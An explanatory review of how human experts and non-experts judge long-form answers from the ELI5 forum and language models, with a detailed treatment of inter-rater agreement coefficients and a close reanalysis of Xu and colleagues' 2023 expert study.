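# Expert agreement when judging long-form answers to questions

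## Long-form questions and the people who judge the answers

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering a question with an explanatory text of a paragraph or more, rather than a name, a date or a short phrase. People do this on web forums, and researchers in language technology use the task to test automatic systems. Two very different texts can both answer such a question well, so researchers cannot mark answers against a key and have instead asked people which answer is better. They first asked members of the public and students, and later experts, meaning raters with a degree or working experience in the field of the question. How far those experts agree matters to anyone who uses their judgments to compare or train systems. Their agreement may well depend on whether researchers ask them to judge the whole answer or to list its flaws.

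### One question and two good answers

On the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where users ask for explanations in very simple terms, someone asked "How does a speaker vibrate at multiple frequencies simultaneously" to bring sounds to the ear. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) showed physics experts two answers to this question. According to one answer, a speaker doesn't vibrate at multiple frequencies simultaneously. When several instruments play at once, the ear or a microphone receives a single sum of all their sounds at any moment, and a speaker is a microphone in reverse. The other answer compares sound to an ocean with a steady wave. If someone pushes a larger, shorter wave into it, the two collide and form a new pattern, and sound waves combine in the same way.

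Both answers correctly make the central point that waves add up. The microphone answer stays closer to the physics, though its wording is loose, since it says "one frequency" where a physicist would say one waveform made up of many frequencies. The ocean answer gives readers who know no physics something to picture, and one expert praised it for that. Another objected that ocean waves are transverse while sound waves are longitudinal, so the picture misleads readers about how the air moves. Which answer is better depends on how much a small technical fault should count against a clear image.

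### ELI5 as a source of questions

Most research on LFQA has drawn its questions from this forum. For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected posts up to July 2018 and kept each question that had at least two more upvotes than downvotes and at least one answer that met the same threshold. That left about 272,000 questions, of which 44.8% are "why" questions and 27.1% are "how" questions. The average answer is 130 words long. They used the answer with the most votes as the reference against which to measure a system's output. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also met the threshold, so the reference was not the only acceptable answer.

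Votes record what the forum's readers liked, which is not quite the same as whether an answer is good. Fan and colleagues read 500 of the reference answers and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question. One that did not told someone whose vision briefly turns white that it was time to see a doctor. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports another weakness in the dataset. At least 81% of the validation questions, which should be new to a system, also appear in the training set with different wording.

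The name "ELI5" does not always refer to the same collection, either. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes the version on the Hugging Face platform, which adds questions from a science forum and a history forum. Researchers still use the dataset. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses a sample of 10,444 of its questions for training and 1,056 for testing.

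### Why a reference answer does not settle the matter

A reference answer works well for short questions. In the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the average answer is two words long, and a program can check whether a system has produced the same words. This method, called exact matching, fails on the two answers about the speaker. One uses "sum" where the other uses "combination", and they share almost no phrases, so if either were the reference, the other would score zero.

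A less strict measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Krishna and colleagues tested how informative it is for ELI5 answers by copying each question five times and submitting the result as an answer. On the validation questions, these copies scored 20.0, higher than two published systems that look up documents before they write (16.1 and 18.5). The longest human answer, measured against the other human answers to the same question, scored 21.2, and the researchers' own system scored 24.4. But when people compared that system's answers with the human ones, they chose the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%, and called the rest ties.

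Human answers score low partly because Reddit users can read the existing replies before they write and may want to add something new, so their answers overlap less than independent ones would. This does not explain why an answer that only repeats the question scores as well as it does. ROUGE-L rewards shared words and length, and a text can have both without answering the question.

### Judges without special knowledge

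Fan and colleagues hired crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge the answers from their first systems. The workers rated how fluent an answer was on a five-point scale, said whether it was correct, and chose between the answers of two systems based on both readability and accuracy. Three different workers made each assessment. The workers judged correctness without supporting documents. In one variant they could reply "I don't know", but they did so only about 8% of the time, which seems low for questions that range from discrete mathematics to the law on first aid.

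The judges in *Hurdles* were 20 volunteers, most of them graduate students in computer science, although later summaries tend to group them with crowd workers as non-experts. Krishna and colleagues did use crowd workers for a different task, finding duplicate questions. Each volunteer saw a question with two answers in random order and chose which answered the question better, which was more coherent, and which was more factually correct. Ties were allowed. Volunteers short of time were told to prioritize choosing the better answer. They could use a search engine, preferably only for Wikipedia, and spent about two minutes on each pair.

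Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave their judges far more to go on. They trained GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to search the web, quote passages from the pages it opened, and write an answer with those passages as references. Fifty-six contractors, from the freelancing platform Upwork and the data-labeling company Surge AI, supplied the human data, including some 21,500 comparisons between answers. A comparison took about ten minutes and went as follows:

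1. The contractor read the first answer with its references and rated how trustworthy the sources were.
2. The contractor marked each claim in the answer for how well the references supported it and how relevant it was to the question.
3. The contractor did the same for the second answer.
4. The contractor compared the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
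5. The contractor weighed all this up in one final rating of overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

The instructions also gave a rough order of priorities for the final rating: first unsupported information, then whether the answer dealt with the core of the question, then extra helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and last, except in extreme cases, irrelevant material. For most of the project, nine out of ten tasks required only the final rating. Nakano and colleagues used only this rating for training and merged "much better" with "better", which reduced each claim-by-claim examination to one of three labels: better, worse or equal.

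Nakano and colleagues used a second, much simpler protocol to compare the model's answers with the top answers from Reddit, which seldom cite anything. They removed the references from the model's answers and hired new contractors, who only had to say which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful to the person who asked. The contractors were told to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The researchers put less trust in these results. They argued that minimal instructions make it harder to know which criteria determine a rater's choice, and that without references even a rater with a search engine often needs expertise to assess the facts.

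In *Hurdles* and *WebGPT*, nearly every pair of answers went to a single rater. For *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues had all their labelers complete a common set of about 100 comparisons to check quality, but the rest of the data has no second rating to compare.

### Why researchers turned to experts

In interviews after the task, the volunteers in *Hurdles* told Krishna and colleagues that they often did not know the technical topics, and that experts in the field would be better judges of correctness. References only partly make up for this lack of knowledge. The *WebGPT* contractors judged whether a claim was *supported*, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge, but a supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong or out of date.

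Omissions are even harder for an outsider to spot, because noticing them requires knowing the subject. Xu and colleagues argue that a handful of retrieved articles cannot replace this knowledge. Their experts' comments support this, pointing out faults that an outsider could easily miss in a fluent paragraph. One answer about blood clots claimed that blood thinners speed up the breakdown of a clot, and the expert pointed out that thinners do not break clots down. Another expert noted that two answers on why men go bald on top both left out heredity.

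Another possible remedy, besides using experts, was to simplify the task. Krishna and colleagues called for this, for example by showing the rater one sentence at a time, because their volunteers had found the length of the answers as tiring as the topics. Nakano and colleagues thought the idea worth pursuing but doubted that their own task would break down easily into smaller ones. Using experts also has a drawback, because the people who ask questions on ELI5 are laypeople, and an expert who rates an answer for clarity has to guess how it reads to someone who does not already know the subject.

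### Three forms of judging

Raters in LFQA studies make three kinds of judgment. *WebGPT* collects all three, and later studies have tended to build on one of them.

| Form | What the rater sees | What the rater does | What label comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between answers | A question and two answers, sometimes with references | Picks the better one, all things considered | A or B; in some studies also a tie or a degree of preference |
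| Rating by criterion | A question and a whole answer, or two answers to compare | Judges each property separately, such as correctness, completeness or clarity | One score, or one yes or no, for each criterion |
| Marking errors | An answer in sentences, claims or passages, often with sources | Marks the faulty spot and says what is wrong with it | A set of places in the text, each with a type of flaw |

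A choice between two answers is quick to record and gives a ranking directly, but it does not show why the rater chose as they did. The volunteers in *Hurdles* noted that it also hides whether both answers were very good or both very poor. Ratings by criterion separate the reasons, but they do not settle how much a point of clarity should count against a point of correctness. Error marking stays closest to the text, but it requires a rater who notices the flaw and a rule for what counts as one flaw.

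The form also determines what kind of agreement researchers can measure. Two raters can choose the same answer, one for its accuracy and the other for its style, or mark the same sentence as false and still prefer different answers. Xu and colleagues asked their experts to choose an answer, say yes or no to whether the choice was hard, and write a justification with quotations from the answers. The experts' views on individual flaws are therefore recorded only as free text, which a researcher must read and code by hand before comparing experts.

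### Who counts as an expert

The 13 experts in that study were freelancers from Upwork. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field of the questions and some work experience in it, for instance as a teacher or a writer of summaries of scientific articles. Their formal qualifications were similar to those of the *WebGPT* contractors, some of whom also came from Upwork and most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. The main difference between the "experts" of 2023 and the "non-experts" of 2021 is that the experts were matched to questions in their own field.

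Other studies require much more expertise. Some have practicing physicians judge medical answers, and some have researchers judge texts on the topic they work on. The word "expert" therefore covers people in quite different positions. A biology graduate who gets a question about blood clots may have to look up the answer. A physician who treats clotting disorders knows the answer and which mistakes would harm a patient. A researcher who works on clotting can name the papers that an answer ought to mention, but may also favor one side in the field's disputes and so have a reason to mark down an answer that a colleague would accept.

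## How agreement between raters is calculated

Two experts may judge an answer for different reasons, but a study of agreement usually records only their labels. The simplest way to compare labels is pairwise agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If two experts each choose the better answer in the same 100 pairs and make the same choice in 80 of them, their agreement is 80%.

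With more than two raters, researchers usually calculate the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, then average those shares across items. Three experts form three pairs. If all three choose the same answer, every pair agrees, and if only two do, one of the three pairs agrees. This average, called pairwise agreement, is different from the share of items on which the experts are unanimous. Three people who choose between two answers by tossing coins are unanimous 25% of the time, but their pairwise agreement is 50%.

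### Correcting for chance

The coin tossers show why 80% is hard to interpret on its own. Two people who ignore the answers altogether will still agree on about half the pairs, or on a third if they choose at random among three options. The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The top of the fraction is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level, and negative below chance. If each expert picks the model's answer 50 times and the human answer 50 times, expected agreement is 0.50. With observed agreement of 0.80, the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

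Observed agreement is a simple count, but expected agreement depends on an assumption about how raters would label items they had not read. The common coefficients differ mainly in this assumption.

| Coefficient | Assumed behavior by chance | Expected agreement | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater uses the labels in his or her own observed proportions | Multiply the two raters' shares for each label, then add the products | Two |
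| Fleiss' kappa | All raters use the labels in the proportions found in the pooled data | Square each label's pooled share, then add the squares | Two or more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a correction for small samples | Almost the same as for Fleiss' kappa when labels are plain categories | Two or more, with gaps allowed |
| Randolph's kappa | Every label is equally likely | 1 divided by the number of labels | Two or more |

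Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more raters, rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008). Scott's pi is older than Cohen's kappa and pools the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It lets researchers weight some disagreements more heavily than others, so that "much better" against "slightly better" counts less than "A" against "B".

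Randolph's kappa makes the same assumption as S, a coefficient from 1954, and has the same weakness, which is that adding a label nobody uses raises its value. If the two experts could also have chosen "tie" but never did, expected agreement would drop to one third and the coefficient would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

Cohen's and Fleiss' coefficients differ when one rater favors a label more than the other does. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, give an example in which two people label 100 uses of the word "okay" as acceptance or acknowledgement. They agree on 65. In all 35 disagreements the first says acceptance and the second acknowledgement, so the first uses "acceptance" 75 times and the second 40 times. Cohen's expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45, which gives a kappa of 0.36. Pooling the labels gives an expected agreement of 0.51 and a coefficient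 of 0.28. (The paper prints 0.418 and 0.27, but the first figure does not follow from its own table.)

Di Eugenio and Glass prefer Cohen's version because raters seldom have identical habits, though they advise reporting the pooled version as well. Artstein and Poesio think the choice should depend on the researcher's purpose. They recommend the pooled version for finding out whether other raters would produce the same labels, because a consistent difference between two raters is a failure to reproduce the labels. Cohen's coefficient is a better guide to how far to trust the labels on which the raters do agree. They give the example of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who seldom agree. When both recommend buying, their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists. In practice the gap between the coefficients is usually small, and it shrinks as agreement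 or the number of raters grows.

### When nearly all choices go one way

The coefficients differ more when experts choose one label much more often than the other. Suppose the two experts again agree on 80 of 100 pairs, but all 80 agreements are for the model's answer. They split the other 20 pairs evenly, so each expert picks the model's answer 90 times and the human answer 10 times. Expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Fleiss' kappa is the same here because both experts pick the model's answer equally often, and alpha also rounds to −0.11. Randolph's kappa stays at 0.60 because it depends only on the observed agreement and the number of labels.

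The coefficient is negative despite 80% agreement because 80% is the lowest agreement these two experts could have had. Each chose the human answer in ten pairs, so they could differ on at most 20 pairs, and they differed on all 20.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because, when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare choices that the other rater also made. Here that share is none out of ten. If five of the ten had coincided, agreement would have been 90% and kappa 0.44. Di Eugenio and Glass are less comfortable with this. In their example, two raters agree on 90 of 100 items, and kappa is 0.80 when the two labels are equally common but −0.048 when one of them makes up 95% of all labels. They would like to call both cases substantial agreement, and suggest also reporting twice the observed agreement minus one, which for two labels is Randolph's kappa. Both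 figures are useful for preference data, because Randolph's kappa counts a shared preference for the model's answers as agreement, while Cohen's shows whether the experts pick out the same exceptions.

Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, had annotators check whether long answers written by a model matched the short answers they were supposed to combine. Average agreement was 98.9%, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. They reasonably attribute the low kappa to the skew in the labels rather than to genuine disagreement. Their figures are exactly what three raters would produce on 60 answers with a single "no" among 180 labels, although the paper reports five raters and its main text gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same question. Data with only one "no" cannot show whether the raters would recognize the same bad answers.

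Percentage agreement is especially misleading when experts mark errors, because most sentences in a decent answer have none. Artstein gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, with about 200 in passages on the renaming of genes. If two annotators each marked 200 words and symbols, with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

### Left and right, or human and model

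So far the label has recorded who wrote the chosen answer, but a researcher could instead record whether that answer was on the left or right of the screen. Suppose that in the skewed example the model's answer was on the left in half of the pairs, both where the experts agreed and where they disagreed. The 80 joint choices of the model's answer become 40 joint choices of left and 40 of right, and the 20 disagreements remain, ten in each direction. Each expert has now chosen left 50 times, so expected agreement falls to 0.50 and Cohen's kappa rises from −0.11 to 0.60, even though both experts chose the same answers as before.

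The two codings correct for different kinds of chance. If two raters recognized the model's style and chose its answer nine times out of ten without reading further, each making exceptions at random, they would agree on about 82% of pairs. Kappa would be about 0 with labels for human and model and 0.64 with labels for left and right. The 0.64 correctly shows that the raters tend to choose the same text, but it doesn't show whether they judge its content. When a study compares two human answers, the human and model labels don't apply, so researchers have to use position or an arbitrary "A" and "B".

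### Ties

Many studies let raters call a pair a tie, so calculating agreement requires a rule for pairs where one expert calls a tie and the other picks an answer. Suppose two experts compare ten pairs, each with one answer from a model and one from a human. They choose the same answer on five pairs, the model's three times and the human's twice. They choose opposite answers on one pair, and on the other four only one expert calls a tie. In total, the first expert chooses the model's answer five times and the human's three times, and the second chooses each four times. Each expert calls two ties.

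| Credit for a tie against a choice | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 0.22 |
| Half | 70% | 52% | 0.38 |
| Full | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |

A researcher could also drop the four pairs and report five agreements out of six, or 83%. Each of these numbers has some justification. A tie is closer to either choice than the choices are to each other, which is a reason to give half credit, but an expert who sees no difference has not confirmed a colleague's preference.

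Expected agreement has to follow the same rule as observed agreement. Raters who choose at random among two answers and a tie agree 33% of the time if pairs where only one rater chose a tie get no credit, and 56% if those pairs get half credit. In the example, someone who used half credit to calculate observed agreement but kept the expected agreement of 36% would report a kappa of 0.53 instead of 0.38.

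The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between two ways of judging. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of model responses, with two annotators per pair. They could choose either response or state no preference. Agreement was 59% if a tie against a choice earned no credit and 81% if it earned full credit, so half credit would give 70%. The same annotators also rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from these ratings. Agreement between the derived preferences was lower than for direct choices with no credit, at 54%, but higher with full credit, at 86%.

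### How much twenty pairs can show

Researchers often measure expert agreement on a small sample because expert time is expensive. Suppose two experts agree on 16 of 20 pairs and use both labels equally often, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. A simple formula for the standard error is the square root of (observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of pairs), divided by (1 − expected agreement). This gives √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) / 0.50, or about 0.18. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 0.25 to 0.95.

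This formula is rough for so few pairs. Wilson's method suits small samples better. It puts the underlying rate of agreement between 58% and 92%, which corresponds to a kappa between 0.17 and 0.84. With 100 pairs and the same 80% agreement, the simple formula gives a kappa between 0.44 and 0.76.

Kappa from a small sample is even less stable when experts choose one kind of answer much more often than the other. Suppose two experts each pick the human answer in two of 20 pairs. Kappa is −0.11 if their picks never overlap and 0.44 if they overlap on one pair.

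Some papers report only that their kappa differs significantly from zero. Artstein and Poesio consider this uninteresting, since experts are expected to do better than random labeling. A confidence interval is more informative, but intervals like those above account only for chance in which pairs were sampled, not for how much the result would change with two other experts.

### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

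Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. Most use the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. The textbook extract *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* also gives Altman's 1991 version, which has the same boundaries but calls agreement from 0 to 0.20 poor, from 0.60 to 0.80 good, and above 0.80 very good.

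Content analysts, who code texts to draw conclusions from them, have been stricter. Krippendorff suggested in 1980 that values above 0.80 were good and that values between 0.67 and 0.80 allowed tentative conclusions. He later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on one scale but too low for a tentative conclusion on Krippendorff's.

The harm done by a given amount of disagreement depends on how the ratings are used, and neither scale was derived from a calculation of that harm. A moderate kappa may be enough to show which of two systems experts prefer on average over thousands of pairs, but far too low for deciding which single medical answer is safe to publish. The cutoffs are also more precise than the measurements. In an example from Di Eugenio and Glass with 125 agreements on 150 items, Cohen's kappa is 0.672 and the pooled version is 0.663, which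 puts them on opposite sides of the 0.67 cutoff. The interval for 16 agreements out of 20 stretches from "slight" to "almost perfect".

### Why coefficients from different studies do not line up

Correcting for chance removes the crudest effect of having fewer or more labels, but kappa still depends on the number of labels, which makes studies harder to compare. If two raters each give the right label 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong label at random, and all labels are equally common, their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. Their raw agreement falls slightly, from 74.5% with two labels to 72.5% with ten. The raters are equally accurate in each case, but with more labels they are less likely to agree by luck or by making the same mistake.

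The examples above show that the coefficient, the treatment of ties, the balance of choices and the coding of sides can each change the result by several tenths. A clinical study that uses Randolph's kappa can therefore report a higher value than one that uses Fleiss' kappa, even if its experts agree no more often.

The selection of items has a similar effect. Experts will agree more often if one answer in each pair is plainly bad than if both are competent. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs on which their annotators' graded preferences differed most, about 13% of the total, and kappa for the preferred response rose from 0.40 to 0.64. The higher kappa is circular as a measure of agreement, because the raters' own disagreement determined which pairs were removed, though this may be a reasonable way to clean training data.

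Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, list three conditions for reproducible agreement: complete written instructions, stated criteria for choosing raters, and raters who work independently. They warn that experts who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know what the research is for, rather than because the instructions lead them to the same label. Three colleagues in one laboratory could therefore have a higher coefficient than three strangers, even if both groups had equally clear instructions.

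### Agreement and correctness

Even a well-measured coefficient shows only that raters give the same labels, and the labels may still be wrong. Shared mistakes can raise agreement while making the labels raters agree on less likely to be correct. With two possible labels, the two raters who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of items if their mistakes are independent, and about 97% of the labels they agree on are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every item, but only 85% of those labels are correct.

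Experts with similar training could easily share mistakes of this kind, for instance by accepting a fluent explanation that their textbooks also get wrong. To detect this, a researcher needs evidence from outside the group. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, looked for such evidence in a different task, which was to label messages teachers had sent to an AI system. Three trained people and five language models labeled 2,560 messages and could give each one several codes from a list of 72, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". Liu and colleagues measured agreement as the number of codes two raters shared, divided by the number at least one of them used. This measure, which does not correct for chance, averaged 0.52 between humans and 0.30 between humans and models.

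Liu and colleagues showed pairs of code sets to an education researcher who had taken no part in the labeling and did not know who or what had produced each set. In the 515 comparisons between a human and a model where the researcher had a preference, the researcher chose the human set 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split, even though by the usual reasoning the models had done worse.

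For some codes, the expert disagreed with the human coders even though the coders had agreed with one another about as well as they did overall. One was the code for skills in English language arts, where agreement among the humans was 0.48. When only one of the two sets contained this code, the expert preferred that set in 61% of cases if a model had applied the code and in 30% if a human had. For the code for planning entire lessons, the figures were 56% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow a reading of these codes. That is plausible because the three coders had held several rounds of discussion to align their understanding, which can spread a mistaken reading as well as a correct one.

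However, the evidence for any single code is weak. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so they may have preferred a set because of some other code in it. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, and "Unit Planning", where the expert rejected every disputed human use, had only three. The study also used only one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the human coders.

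## The 2023 study of experts comparing ELI5 answers

In 2023, Xu and colleagues had experts read two long answers and choose the better one, as students and contractors had done in earlier studies. The experts often disagreed, and Xu and colleagues concluded that this was because experts value the properties of an answer differently. Their figures support the finding that experts disagree, but the explanation is less secure because it rests on the reasons the experts wrote down, and the researchers never had two experts rate the same flaw.

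### The experts, the questions and the form

Xu and colleagues wanted three experts in each of seven fields. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial with five questions, but only 13 met the requirements and were willing to continue. There were three experts each in biology and history, two each in physics and economics, and one each in chemistry, law, and technology/computer science. Each expert judged all 20 questions in their field, which produced 260 judgments of 140 pairs of answers.

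The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on a question, compared with about two minutes for Krishna and colleagues' volunteers. Xu and colleagues attributed the loss of candidates to the expertise, time and attention the task required. Low pay probably contributed too, since at $3.25 per question an expert earned between $6.50 and $13 an hour.

The questions came from ELI5 and from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum about history. Xu and colleagues used only posts from July to December 2021 because the model they wanted to test, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was trained on text up to June 2021, which could have included older questions and their answers. In 75 of the pairs, one answer was by this model and the other was a human answer with many upvotes. In the other 65, both answers were human, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. Most fields had ten pairs of each kind, but history had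 15 with a model's answer and only five with two human answers, because few history questions had answers of moderate length.

The experts had to pick answer A or answer B, with no option for a tie. They then said whether the choice was difficult, for instance because the two answers were equally good or bad, and explained it in a paragraph that averaged 174 words. Above the box for this paragraph, Xu and colleagues listed points on which to compare the answers, where relevant:

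- whether the question contains a false assumption, and whether the answers correct it
- whether the answers cover every part of the question
- grammar mistakes that make an answer hard to understand
- whether the answers are easy to follow
- irrelevant information
- factual errors, with a quotation, an explanation and if possible a link to a source

Experts could add other points. The list makes the paragraphs easier to compare, but it also means the experts did not come up with their criteria unaided.

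### How often the experts agreed

| Field | Experts | Chose the human answer with more upvotes | Chose the model's answer over a human one | Fleiss' kappa | Questions with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 76.7% | 53.3% | 0.52 | 13 of 20 |
| Physics | 2 | 50% | 65% | 0.50 | 15 of 20 |
| Economics | 2 | 60% | 90% | 0.40 | 14 of 20 |
| History | 3 | 80% | 24.4% | 0.65 | 15 of 20 |
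| Chemistry | 1 | 70% | 50% | – | – |
| Law | 1 | 60% | 90% | – | – |
| Technology and computer science | 1 | 40% | 60% | – | – |

Xu and colleagues do not print the last column, but it follows from an appendix in which they tested a newer model, text-davinci-003, as a judge. They used only the questions on which all the experts in a field had agreed. They gave the model two questions per field as examples and tested it on the rest (11 in biology, 13 in physics, 12 in economics and 13 in history). Adding back the two examples per field gives 57 of 80 questions on which the experts were unanimous. The counts fit all four kappas if the label used to calculate kappa is the position of the chosen answer, A or B.

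Two experts judging the same question made the same choice 78% of the time by these counts. Xu and colleagues estimate pairwise agreement at 0.80 but do not show the calculation. Both figures are well above the 50% that coin tossing would produce. They cover only four fields, because chemistry, law and technology each had a single expert, so 60 of the 140 questions have no second judgment.

Agreement on the Landis and Koch scale was fair in economics, moderate in physics and biology, and substantial in history. These estimates are too imprecise to conclude that historians agree more than economists. If the two economists had agreed on one more question, their kappa would have risen from 0.40 to 0.50, the same as in physics. The simple formula for the standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.80 for economics and from 0.39 to 0.91 for history. The economics and physics estimates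 are also each based on only two people, and another pair might agree more or less.

The history questions may also have been easier to judge. When experts compared a human answer with the model's in history, the human answers averaged 356 words and the model's about 85. One answer was often so much fuller than the other that experts could easily have preferred the same one, even if they valued different qualities.

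Xu and colleagues observe that experts agreed more often when comparing two human answers than when one answer came from the model, but they give no separate figures. This may hold for the four fields together, and a plausible reason is that an answer with few upvotes is sometimes plainly worse. In economics, however, the two experts agreed more often on pairs that included a model answer. They chose the model's answer in 18 of their 20 judgments of these ten pairs, so they agreed on all ten if their two choices of a human answer were on the same question, and on eight if they were on different questions. Since they agreed on 14 questions in all, they agreed on only four or six of the ten pairs of human answers.

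The same two rare choices show how much kappa depends on how the labels are coded. With "human" and "model" as labels, kappa for those ten pairs would be 1 (perfect agreement) if the two choices fell on the same question and −0.11 (below chance) if they did not.

The gap between the experts' 0.80 and the 73% that Nakano and colleagues measured among their contractors does not show that expertise raises agreement. The contractors could call a tie, and if one called a tie while another chose an answer, that counted as half an agreement. In the data that Xu and colleagues obtained from that project, about 26% of the comparisons between two model answers were ties. If the contractors used ties as often when their agreement was measured, chance alone would produce 53% agreement, and their kappa would be about 0.42, close to that of the economists. They also mostly compared two answers by similar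 models, which is probably harder than comparing a Reddit post with a model's paragraph.

Xu and colleagues report that the experts slightly preferred the model's answers, at 61.8%. This figure is the average of the percentages for the seven fields, each weighted equally. If each judgment is weighted equally instead, the model won 78 of 145, or 54%, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Either way, the result is mainly of historical interest, because text-davinci-002 dates from 2022 and had no access to sources.

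### Three questions and the experts' reasons

To explain the disagreements, Xu and colleagues reproduce two experts' reasons for their judgments on each of three questions, along with the properties the researchers identified in those reasons.

The two physics experts disagreed about which answer to the loudspeaker question was better. One chose the microphone answer because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, a reason Xu and colleagues coded as factuality. The other preferred the ocean answer because it was visual and easy to understand, which the researchers coded as use of an example and ease of following.

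The two experts may value different things. Waves of both types add up in the same way, so a physicist could know about the fault and consider it harmless in an explanation for beginners. But the expert who liked the ocean image does not mention the fault in the printed extract, and may not have noticed it. The two differed in what they value only if that expert did notice it.

The economics experts disagreed about two answers to a simpler question, "What are toll roads or 'turnpikes' used for?" Answer A describes one road near the writer's house, which a private company built on private land as a shortcut between two state roads. Its tolls repay the investment and cover maintenance and snow removal. In Answer B's more general account, toll money usually maintains the road, may serve as a travel tax for other state projects, and sometimes only pays for construction, after which the toll ends.

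The expert who chose A said it better answered the original question, though both answers could have gone into more detail. The expert who chose B objected that A explains only one use of tolls when the question calls for a broader answer, and that A contains irrelevant information. Xu and colleagues present this as another case of experts valuing different aspects. But they coded both experts' reasons as completeness, adding relevance for the expert who chose B, so the two experts applied the same criterion and reached opposite results.

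The definition of completeness allows experts to disagree about which answer is more complete. Xu and colleagues call an answer complete if it deals properly with every part of the question, or if it supplies whatever a reader needs to make the matter clear. An expert who takes completeness to mean a full account of how a toll works can prefer A, while one who takes it to mean covering the various uses of tolls can prefer B. These two experts would probably still have disagreed if the researchers had asked only which answer was more complete. Giving completeness the same weight in both their verdicts would not have resolved the disagreement either.

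In the biology case, the experts agreed on which answer was better but not on what was wrong with the other one. The question was how the body makes sperm, specifically how a sperm cell ends up with an X or a Y chromosome. Answer A, written from an admittedly hazy memory of high school, explains at some length that ordinary cells copy complete pairs of chromosomes but reproductive cells receive one chromosome from each pair, so a man's XY pair produces sperm with an X and sperm with a Y. Answer B explains in two sentences that sperm come from one copy and two splits, with the second split producing an X sperm and a Y sperm.

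Both experts chose A. One wrote that the answers "state the same information almost word for word" but that A gave a clearer example. The other wrote that B lacked detail and did not distinguish between men and women, while A was more comprehensive and flowed better. A study that recorded only their choices would show full agreement on this question, even though they disagreed about whether B left anything out.

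B also contains a mistake that neither expert mentions in the extracts. The X and Y chromosomes normally separate in the first of the two divisions, and the two copies of each separate in the second. The experts may have pointed this out in the parts of their comments that Xu and colleagues cut. If not, both experts missed a factual error in B, even though they agreed that the other answer was better.

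The researchers chose these three cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how common each pattern is. They do show that experts can agree on which answer is better but disagree about the answers' flaws, or agree about the flaws but prefer different answers. At least one disagreement also has a different source from the one Xu and colleagues name.

### What the experts and the *WebGPT* contractors wrote about

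Xu and colleagues also randomly sampled 50 justifications from their experts and 50 from the contractors who had judged answers for *WebGPT*, all comparing one human answer with one model answer. For each justification, they marked which of nine properties the rater mentioned and which of those had decided the choice. The properties were factuality, completeness, ease of understanding, relevance, structure, grammar, use of examples, specificity and conciseness.

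| Property | Experts | *WebGPT* contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality, mentioned | 36 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Completeness, decisive | 12 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Ease of understanding, decisive | Same frequency in both groups, and the most often decisive property in each | |
| Conciseness and specificity, decisive | Less often | Far more often |

Experts mentioned factuality more than any other property, but ease of understanding decided more of their choices. This may be because some errors were too small to change an expert's choice, or because both answers had errors. The difference is some evidence that experts trade properties off against one another, as Xu and colleagues say. It does not show that different experts make different trade-offs, because the totals combine all the experts' reasons.

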